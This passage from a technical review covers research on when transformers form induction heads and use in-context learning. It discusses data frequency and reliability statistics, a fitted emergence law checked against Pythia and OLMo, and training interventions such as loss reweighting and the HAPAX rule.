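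Skewed frequencies prevented much of this loss. The table gives accuracy on new people at the end of training, when all people were equally common and when their frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1:

| Facts replaced in the first paragraph | Equal frequencies | Zipf exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Rare people appear too seldom for the model to learn their facts well, so it still needs the context. The theorem of Musat and colleagues describes a similar effect, in which rare tokens still contribute to the induction head's gradient after a network has memorised the common ones. But the skew did not fully offset higher error rates.

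### Choosing between memory and context

With exponent 1 and 1% errors, whether the model relied on memory or context came to depend on how common a person was. During training, it came to rely more on memory for the most common 5% of people, but it followed the context throughout for the rarest 5%. Sometimes it could correctly recall a rare person's fact without context, but still gave the altered fact when the context contained one. This makes sense if the model's memory of rare people is less reliable than the text.

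Skewed frequencies without errors did not produce this policy. The model still mostly followed the context, however high its confidence in the memorized fact. If a fraction *p* of the facts in the first paragraph are wrong, a model that copies them into the second is right a fraction $1-p$ of the time. With 1% errors, memory is the better guide once it is more than 99% reliable, which is possible for people who appear often in the training data but not for those who appear rarely. Without errors, copying is always right, so training never rewards relying on memory over the context.

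The skew also had to be moderate. At exponent 0.5, the model gradually lost the ability to use the context, as it did with equal frequencies. At exponent 2, it failed to develop recall. The Omniglot networks memorised common characters very well at high exponents, but Chan and colleagues tested memory on the ten most common characters, while Kim and colleagues tested randomly chosen people. At exponent 2, ten of the 50,000 people make up 94% of the data, so a randomly chosen person has hardly appeared in training.

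### The same pattern in Pythia and OLMo

To see whether ordinary language models develop in the same way, Kim and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and of OLMo-7B, another open language model. They tested recall with the capitals of real countries, and the use of context with 100 invented countries and their invented capitals. For the conflict test, they gave wrong capitals for real countries in the prompt.

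Both models learned to use the context before they could recall capitals reliably. When the prompt conflicted with its memory, Pythia at first followed the prompt and later relied more on memory, though it remained good at using the invented capitals. At the end of training, Pythia gave the remembered capital in 87% of conflicts and the one in the prompt in 5%. OLMo's figures were 55% and 39%. Among Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the larger ones relied more on memory.

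These checks show the same order of events as the biographies, but they do not establish that the causes are the same, because nobody altered the training data of Pythia or OLMo. Capitals are also common facts, so the test gives little evidence about whether these models would rely more on the context for rare facts.

Later training can reverse the preference. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the two models to follow instructions, Pythia gave the capital stated in the prompt in 78% of conflicts and OLMo in 72%. In the biography model, 500 further steps on data about 1,000 people changed the balance. Data without errors made the model follow the context more, while data with errors made it rely more on memorized facts when its confidence was high.

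### Separate representations for context and query

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the conflict by changing the network instead of the data. They first examined the vector that a trained transformer computes for the query image. At exponent 2, the vectors formed separate clusters for different characters but hardly changed when the context gave a character a different label. At exponent 0, the vectors changed with the label in the context but did not separate the characters well. At exponent 1, they separated the characters to some extent and also changed somewhat with the label. Chen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of information interfere because they share one space.

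Their alternative, CoQE, keeps them apart. An image-processing network converts each image into a vector without access to the others. A transformer reads only the labelled examples and produces a vector for each class in the context. The network also stores one vector per class in its weights. For classes that appear in the context, the new vector replaces the stored one. The score of class *c* for a query *x* is then the inner product

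$$s_c = \langle \omega_c, \phi(x)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the query's vector and $\omega_c$ is the vector of the class, from either the context or the weights.

The table gives accuracy after 100,000 training steps on data in which 90% of sequences were bursty. It lists the in-context test first and the in-weights test second. The last two networks have the same number of parameters.

| Network | Exponent 0 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
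|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers, 0.9 million parameters | 73% / 4% | 84% / 65% | 50% / 98% |
| Transformer, 4 layers, 2 million parameters | 50% / 63% | 50% / 83% | 51% / 99% |
| CoQE, 2 million parameters | 91% / 89% | 92% / 90% | 88% / 68% |

CoQE did well on both tests at exponents 0 and 1, so it did not need skewed data. At exponent 2, it kept its in-context learning but memorised less than the ordinary transformers.

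Separation alone did not achieve this. In an ablation, Chen and colleagues found that in-context accuracy fell to 55% when they did not add growing random noise to the context-based scores during training, and the vectors from the context became nearly the same as the stored ones. A built-in rule also resolves part of the conflict by giving the context priority for any class it contains.

The evidence that a shared space causes the conflict is weaker than the evidence that CoQE works. Chen and colleagues proved that standard attention cannot in general separate its output into one vector for the context and another for the query, but a model could still support both kinds of learning without that separation. Reddy's two-layer transformer learned both when the data required them, and so did most of the transformers that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained on mixed frequencies.

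CoQE also needs a task that clearly separates the examples from the query, and its theory covers only single-value answers. Chen and colleagues adapted it to GPT-2 for short arithmetic problems by preventing the question from attending to the facts given before it. Ordinary text has no such fixed division, since each word is first predicted and then becomes context for later words.

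## Word-pair statistics that decide whether language models form induction heads

An induction head lowers a language model's loss only where a word recurs and is followed by the same word as before. How often this happens depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues measured how such repeated word pairs affect small language models they trained from scratch, first on web pages and then on artificial text with controlled statistics.

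### Training on web text

Most of the models were two-layer versions of GPT-2 with eight attention heads per layer and about 50 million parameters. Each trained on one billion tokens of web text from CC-100. The weights change once per batch, a set of sequences that the model processes together. In one series, Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. In another, they kept 16 sequences per batch and varied the context size (sequence length) from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

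For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head against the number of updates and fitted three straight segments to the curve, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is where the rise begins, and the slope of the rise shows how quickly the head develops.

Larger batches made induction heads emerge after fewer updates but did not clearly change how steeply the scores rose. Longer contexts made the heads emerge earlier and also made the rise steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. These models' scores can still look high, because a head with only four tokens to attend to gives each one a quarter of its attention on average. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score must reach 0.72 with four tokens, or 0.16 with 16, to be distinguishable from chance.

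A longer context gives the model more tokens per update, but also more repeated pairs in each sequence. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size and used contexts of 64 tokens, short enough that many natural passages contain no repeated pair. They then varied the share of passages with at least one repeated pair by selecting which passages to include. A higher share gave a steeper rise and stronger heads, but did not significantly move the emergence point. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed.

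Aoyama and colleagues concluded that the number of tokens per update determines when the rise begins, and that repetition determines how steep it is. This is plausible. An update averages the gradient over all the tokens in the batch, so a larger batch makes the gradient less noisy and the model needs fewer updates to make the same progress. Repetition determines how much copying helps once a head can copy.

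The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the timing is weaker than the evidence that it affects the slope. Over a handful of runs, more repetition went with earlier emergence (a correlation of −0.64), but this could be chance. In Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, repetition clearly shortened the plateau.

### A law for the emergence point

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, including larger GPT-2-style models with up to 350 million parameters and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. With batch size *B* and context size *C*, the number of updates before the emergence point is

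$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000.$$

Each update uses *BC* tokens, so the number of training tokens is

$$N = UBC = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, $16^{0.63}$ is about 5.7 and $1{,}024^{0.38}$ is about 13.9. Multiplying *T* by both numbers gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each.

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations from three random starting points each. The averages show how closely the formula fits:

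| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Whether they form "earlier" therefore depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

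Model size had no detectable effect. Adding it to the formula changed almost nothing, and its coefficient was close to zero. Olsson and colleagues likewise observed that models of very different sizes went through the phase change at about the same time.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because *B* and *C* appear on both sides of the comparison and the number of tokens per update varied by a factor of thousands. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. The exponents are less certain than two decimal places suggest. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to the six repeated configurations, the exponent for batch size was 0.47 instead of 0.37.

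Earlier emergence did not always mean a better model. With the total number of tokens fixed, increasing the batch size up to 64 lowered the final loss on new text. Beyond that the loss rose again, probably because the models received too few updates.

### Frequency and reliability

The share of passages with a repeated pair doesn't distinguish a passage with one repetition from a passage with twenty. Aoyama and colleagues replaced it with two measures. Repetition frequency, written $P(A,B,\dots,A)$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, written $P(B \mid A,B,\dots,A)$, is the share of those recurring tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence.

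Take these ten words as a whole context:

*the old cat chased the dog and the old man*

Three of the words repeat earlier ones (the second and third "the" and the second "old"), so the frequency is 3/10. Copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence would be right only for the third "the", which precedes "old" as the first one did. The second "the" precedes "dog", a new word, and the second "old" precedes "man" instead of "cat". The reliability is therefore 1/3.

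For longer texts, both numbers follow from counts. If $c(w)$ is the number of times that token *w* occurs in a context of length *n*, and $c(b)$ the number of times that pair *b* occurs, then

$$P_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad P_B = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability. Their product is the share of tokens at which copying an earlier pair gives the right answer.

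Frequency and reliability also describe burstiness more precisely. When Chan and colleagues made a sequence bursty, the query's character recurred more often and always with the same label, which raised both at once.

### Sixty models on controlled text

Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated 64-token sequences from these counts. The first half of each sequence followed the counts but repeated no token. In the second half, one random draw at each step decided whether the next token would repeat an earlier one, and another decided whether a repeated token would be followed by the same token as before. This let them vary the two probabilities separately.

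They trained one two-layer model for each combination of ten frequencies, from 0.01 to 0.9, and six reliabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9. Lowering either value far enough prevented induction heads from forming. At a frequency of 0.1, heads still formed at every reliability from 0.3 upwards, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even when 90% of the tokens were recurrences. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with those values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads.

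Aoyama and colleagues summarised the grid with a smooth formula for the best prefix-matching score:

$$\text{PS} \approx \sigma\big(4.299\,[\,0.472\ln P_A + 1.251\ln P_B + 2.322\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The coefficient for reliability is more than two and a half times the coefficient for frequency. The predicted score is 0.5 on the boundary

$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}.$$

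The boundary gives these values:

| Frequency | Reliability on the boundary | Repeated pairs per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 146 |

As the last column shows, models need sixteen times as many repeated pairs to form induction heads from text in which most recurrences are misleading as from text in which recurrences are rare but dependable. The number of repeated pairs is therefore not the only factor.

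The curve is only approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, it puts the required reliability at 0.37, but the model trained at a reliability of 0.3 also formed induction heads. The formula predicts a score of only 0.24 for that model.

A simple calculation suggests why reliability counts for more. Suppose that the weights already give B a probability *q*, from ordinary word-pair statistics, while B actually follows in a fraction *r* of the cases where A recurs. A head that corrects the probability from *q* to *r* lowers the average loss at those positions by

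$$r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}.$$

If *q* is 5%, for example, the head gains 0.02 nats per recurrence at a reliability of 0.1 and 2.4 nats at a reliability of 0.9. Even if recurrences make up 90% of the tokens in the unreliable text and only 10% in the reliable text, the gain per token is about thirteen times as large in the reliable text. This is because frequency only changes how often the head can copy, while reliability determines how much each copy adds to what the weights already supply.

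### The boundary and natural text

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four large text collections. The table gives the averages for sequences of 64 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary, next to the reliability that the fitted boundary would require at that frequency:

| Collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
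| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile, which mixes web pages with other kinds of text, lies above the boundary. Yet CC-100 produced induction heads with contexts of 64 tokens after about 20,000 updates. CC-100 is below the boundary even with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where it has a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, because the boundary at that frequency requires a reliability of 0.21. The comparison is inexact because the artificial text had controlled statistics only in its second half, where recurrences are naturally more common, but doubling both values for 64-token CC-100 sequences would still leave them below the boundary.

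The most likely reason is that the artificial text applied the same reliability to every token. In real text, a rare surname almost always precedes or follows the same first name, while "the" can precede almost anything. An average of 0.07 can therefore include many pairs reliable enough to be worth copying, and a head can learn to copy those specifically. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a realistic model of language. The experiment shows that reliability matters more than frequency, but its numerical boundary is not a sound basis for predicting whether a given text collection will produce induction heads.

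The choice of vocabulary also affects how often pairs repeat. A smaller vocabulary splits more words into fragments, and when a split word recurs, its fragments form repeated pairs. Some of the repetition in language-model training therefore comes from how the tokenizer divides the text.

### Nine artificial languages

Languages can differ in other properties even when frequency and reliability are fixed. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from nine artificial languages with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens to test three of these.

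Local dependency means that the current token affects which token comes next. Categoriality means that tokens fall into groups with similar successors, much as nouns and verbs do. The overall distribution of tokens was Zipfian, uniform or Gaussian. The properties combine in nine ways instead of twelve, because without local dependency every token has the same successors, so tokens cannot form distinct groups.

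The table shows where prefix-matching scores indicated an induction head. Each column gives the frequency and then the reliability:

| Language | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local dependency, any distribution | No | No | No |
| Local dependency without categories, any distribution | No | No | Yes |
| Local dependency with categories, uniform or Gaussian | No | No | Yes |
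| Local dependency with categories, Zipfian | No | Yes | Yes |

Every language with local dependency produced induction heads when word pairs repeated often and reliably, whatever its categories or frequency distribution, and none did when pairs hardly repeated. Zipfian frequencies and categories mattered only between these extremes, and only in combination. Skewed frequencies had also helped in the classification tasks of Chan and colleagues and of Reddy, but here they could not make up for a lack of repeated pairs.

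The finding that induction heads need local dependency is less certain. Models trained on languages without it had low prefix-matching scores even at 0.9 / 0.9, but some of them scored well on the other two measures, logit contribution and accuracy. They had learned to copy, apparently without the usual attention pattern, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain how. The label "no local dependency" is also only partly accurate for this text, because forcing pairs to repeat makes each token depend on earlier ones. The next token was also much harder to predict from the current one in these languages, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty per token, compared with about 6.2 to 6.5 in the languages with local dependency.

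Experiments show that the two heads of the circuit respond to different statistics. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before. With repetition within the context, the previous-token head formed first and the induction head followed. With all repetition removed, neither formed in any of ten runs, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next. In a second language, where the next token also depended on the token before the current one, the previous-token head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented induction from forming. Dependence on earlier tokens can thus produce the previous-token head on its own, but the induction head needs repetition within the context.

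### Longer contexts: earlier or later?

In the experiments on web text, longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, but in recall tasks, longer sequences delayed them, both in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues and in the theory of Muşat and colleagues.

Aoyama and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three effects of a longer context: more tokens per update, more repeated pairs, and more distractors, which make the right token harder to find. The first two speed up learning and seem to dominate in language modelling, while results on recall tasks mainly reflect the third. In a task with a single query per sequence, extra pairs add distractors but no further answers to learn from, whereas in language modelling every extra token adds a prediction that contributes to the gradient.

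The fitted law allows a rough check. If the context doubles while the batch size halves, the number of tokens per update stays the same, and the law gives a change in the number of updates by a factor of

$$2^{0.37-0.62} = 2^{-0.25} \approx 0.84.$$

Longer contexts still help by about 16%, so the number of tokens per update cannot fully explain their benefit. The additional repeated pairs may explain the rest.

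The benefit of longer contexts may not continue indefinitely. In further runs with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest contexts seemed to delay the emergence point again. Aoyama and colleagues suggest, as a plausible but not established explanation, that the gains from more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder. They add that the law may hold only before that point. No experiment has varied the number of distractors in natural text while keeping the number of tokens and the amount of repetition constant.

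### Induction circuits in billion-parameter models

The evidence for the law comes from small models and Pythia, so other published language models offer an independent test. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it spread its attention evenly across tokens.

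The circuit appeared within roughly the first 2% of training in all three models, but the heads in it kept changing. Of all the heads that passed the test either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMoE, one of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 to 3 times the even level, and the other fell from 156 times the even level to the even level itself.

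Xu tested whether such changes mattered by removing heads. In Pythia, three early induction heads later shifted to attending mostly to the first token of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10 percentage points early in training but had no effect at the end of training. One of OLMoE's declining heads instead shifted to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points, although it no longer looked like an induction head. Attention scores can therefore overstate how much of the circuit has disappeared.

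Comparing the timing with the law requires each model's batch size and context size. Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens for the original OLMo-1B. *OLMoE* (2024) lists batches of 1,024 sequences for OLMoE and 512 for the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B that Xu studied, with 4,096 tokens per sequence in both. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports batches of 512 sequences for OLMo 2 1B, and its token counts imply that these sequences were also 4,096 tokens long.

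| Model | Emergence point from the law | Measured timing, in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.82 billion | Between 1.07 and 2.1 billion |
| OLMo-1B, original | 1.27 billion | Copying passes the threshold between 8 and 12 billion |
| OLMo 1B, July 2024 | 0.69 billion | First head by 2 or 10 billion, three heads by 23 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.69 billion | Between 1 and 21 billion |
| OLMoE | 1.07 billion | Present by 20 billion, the first saved stage |

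The Pythia results fit reasonably well, though the law was derived partly from these models. Howe tested five series of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and in all of them the prefix-matching score and copying jumped between the same two checkpoints. Xu dates the circuit in Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens, but the main comparison included no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. Xu's separate measurement at 2.1 billion already shows a head at 125 times the even level.

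The original OLMo-1B fits the law badly. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out because they expected the phase change to come before its first saved checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, but Howe's measurements contradict this. Howe set the threshold at 2 nats of improvement on the second copy of a random sequence, and after 8 billion tokens the model had reached only 0.71. Some copying had evidently begun by then, and the law predicts when the rise starts, not when it crosses a threshold. Even so, the crossing came six to nine times later than the predicted start, while Pythia's whole rise was over within a factor of about two and a half.

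The other models' saved checkpoints are too far apart to test the prediction firmly. OLMo 2 1B had no copying advantage at 1 billion tokens, somewhat after the predicted start. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that it could copy repeated labels by 21 billion. For the July 2024 OLMo, Xu gives two different points in training for the first induction head. Xu also says this model was trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, but Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists Dolma. The comparison with OLMoE therefore may not isolate the effect of architecture as intended.

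Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the delay in OLMo-1B. Among 30 of Howe's small transformers that differed only in random seed, the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A lack of repetition is not an obvious cause either, since repetitions are more frequent and more reliable in Dolma than in CC-100. The learning rate is a better candidate because the law omits it. Halving it in Howe's small models made the interval between the previous-token head and the induction head 2.27 times as long. OLMo-1B also used about 4.2 million tokens per update, twice the largest number in the data used to derive the law.

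## Adding or removing copyable text in language-model pretraining

Pythia and OLMo differ in more than their training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of copyable text. Several groups have therefore repeated pretraining on ordinary text while varying how much copying helps a model predict it. These changes control induction heads fairly well, at least in small models. Whether in-context learning also changes depends largely on how researchers measure it.

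### Reweighting the copyable tokens

Every token normally counts equally in the loss. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, multiplied the loss weight of copyable tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each value. The models were two-layer attention-only transformers with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, trained on part of the Pile.

To choose the tokens, they measured how each head responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular token in its context. For head *C* and a token *y* that follows the context *x*, this susceptibility is

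$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

The covariance is taken over small random variations of the weights *w* around their trained values. Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, *L* is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of head *C* vary. The susceptibilities of all 16 heads to many tokens form a matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern across the heads. The second pair links repeated word pairs to the induction circuit. In a scientific abstract about an enzyme, for example, it picks out rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onward.

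When these tokens had a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed, and the previous-token heads were weaker too. Higher weights made induction heads form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with the fourfold weight often had three.

### The same tokens at different times

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, asked whether the effect of copyable tokens changes during training. They define the influence of sample *i* on sample *j* as

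$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_i(w),\ \ell_j(w)\big],$$

again over small variations of the weights, now around a saved stage of training. If it is negative, extra weight on one sample lowers the loss on the other.

They trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps. They then measured influence between artificial sequences whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. As the induction heads formed, the repeated halves of different sequences suddenly began to influence each other strongly. The first halves, which contained nothing to copy, showed no such change.

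In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave copyable tokens four times their normal weight for only 500 steps. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000 in their 3-million-parameter transformer. Extra weight in the first 500 steps, or between steps 1,000 and 1,500, delayed the heads or kept them from forming stably. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed. In later windows, it made them form sooner, by about step 5,000 in some runs. All the runs used the same initial parameters and data order, which isolates the effect of timing, but the experiment doesn't show how much that effect varies between random seeds.

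In Wang and Murfet's models, a fourfold weight helped even though it applied from the first step. The weighting also continued through the later period, so its later benefit may have outweighed any early harm.

### The training samples behind induction heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* starts from whole training sequences and estimates how much each one strengthens a particular head. The score of a sample *z* is

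$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, *f* measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the right token on repeated random sequences, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation covers only the head's own weights. A high score means that a training step on this sample would move those weights towards better copying.

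The researchers scored all the sequences that Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters were trained on while their induction heads formed, about 0.8 to 1.2 million per model. Among samples with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. This top 10% included computer code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg", as well as the XML and LaTeX files. Samples that scored highly for one induction head also tended to score highly for the others.

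The models were then retrained with changes to at most about 10% of the samples. Removing the most influential samples made induction heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect. But none of the influential samples is indispensable. Prefix-matching scores eventually reached similar levels in all conditions, and in the smallest model the heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in the window did not contribute to training.

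Adding artificial text had a similar effect. The researchers used a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the prefix-matching score at the end of the window by 10% to 16%, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself.

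### Steady data and a sudden change

Although the heads appeared suddenly, the influential samples were spread evenly over training. To test whether their original position mattered, the researchers replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps. Samples from every period worked clearly better than random replacements. The circuit can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in the data. This fits Reddy's formula, in which the parts of the circuit amplify one another while the data stay the same.

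*Mechanistic Data Attribution* proposes a different explanation, that induction heads form once the model has seen enough copyable text. The timing experiment by Lee and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. If only the total amount mattered, giving copyable text extra weight in the first 500 steps should have made the heads form earlier, but it delayed them.

The even spread itself is consistent with the timing experiment. The replacement samples came from other periods, but the model always trained on them while its heads were forming. Lee and colleagues instead changed when the model received the extra weight. Together, the experiments suggest that a sample's effect depends heavily on the model's state when it trains on the sample, and only slightly on the sample's place in the original data order.

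*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also reports that in-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they were delayed. It presents this as causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. But it measures in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. Late in a text there is more to copy, so this measure improves when a model copies better, even if the model gets no better at few-shot tasks.

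### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated copying from few-shot tasks with a training rule called HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The rule leaves the text unchanged but drops the loss at every position in the set

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i<j\,\}.$$

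These are the positions where a token completes a pair that appeared earlier in the same context. In *the old cat chased the dog and the old man*, only the second "old" is such a position. The word stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it there.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from scratch, each with 1 billion parameters and Pythia's architecture and settings. They trained both on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, but excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the HAPAX model's loss.

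The HAPAX rule removes the reward for copying and also trains the model not to copy. When a token recurs, the next prediction counts toward the loss only if a new token follows, so in the cases that count, copying the token that followed it earlier is wrong. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, these recurrences have a reliability of zero. Consistent with this, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated passages of natural text fell during training.

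In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads abruptly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

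In a control run, Şahin and colleagues dropped the loss on the same number of positions as in the HAPAX run, but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.5% in the control, 93.7% in the ordinary model and 13.3% in the HAPAX model, so losing a third of the training signal does not explain the HAPAX model's low accuracy.

They had also tried to suppress induction heads directly, but training still produced copying as long as it lowered the loss. When they penalised the attention pattern of an induction head on the training text, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

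Some prefix matching remained even under HAPAX. One reason may be that previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the fragments of a word. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So a few heads seem to have a slight tendency to match prefixes before any training.

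### Few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve

Şahin and colleagues distinguish extractive tasks, whose answer is in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, whose answer the model has to supply. For example, choosing the first of five listed words is extractive, and giving Egypt's capital after seeing "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" is abstractive.

HAPAX did badly on extractive tasks. Its accuracy at choosing the first of five words was 17%, compared with 96% for the ordinary model. On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, the two models had similar averages. In some of these tasks there are only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer:

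| Abstractive tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of words | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classification of passages | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

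Excluding the answer from the examples makes the comparison unfair because it penalises copying and favours a model trained to avoid repetition. In a sentiment task with two labels, for example, it leaves all five examples with the label that is wrong for the test item. The ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 65% to 3%, while HAPAX's rose from 17% to 37%. HAPAX's higher average is therefore weak evidence that it was better at abstraction.

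The evidence that abstraction survived is stronger. Excluding the answer hardly changed the results for translation or for word forms and meanings, and HAPAX did at least as well as the ordinary model on both groups of tasks. HAPAX also named the right capital 42% of the time, compared with 30% for the ordinary model. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples.

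The main comparison has only one random seed per condition. Its significance tests account for chance differences between test questions but not between training runs. Şahin and colleagues later added two seeds, trained on different hardware and with a different number format. The ordinary models had eight and nine heads scoring above 0.8, and the HAPAX models had one and two. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results, with average abstractive accuracy of 23.0% for the ordinary model and 25.2% for HAPAX.

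A stricter version of HAPAX also dropped the loss on near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a preceding space. It affected 52.5% of tokens, and average abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9%. This decline is hard to interpret because the stricter rule probably removed much useful training signal unrelated to copying.

### What the gap between early and late tokens measures

HAPAX also shows how much the usual loss-based measure depends on copying. This measure, the advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th, rose suddenly early in training in the ordinary models. In the HAPAX models it never rose suddenly, and it later became negative. When Şahin and colleagues counted only texts in which copying could predict neither token, the sudden rise also disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models had similar curves.

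In the two added seeds, the ordinary model's advantage on late tokens peaked at step 1,600, but abstractive few-shot accuracy, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until step 3,000. It then rose in both at about the same time. The phase change therefore does not appear to be necessary for abstractive few-shot learning.

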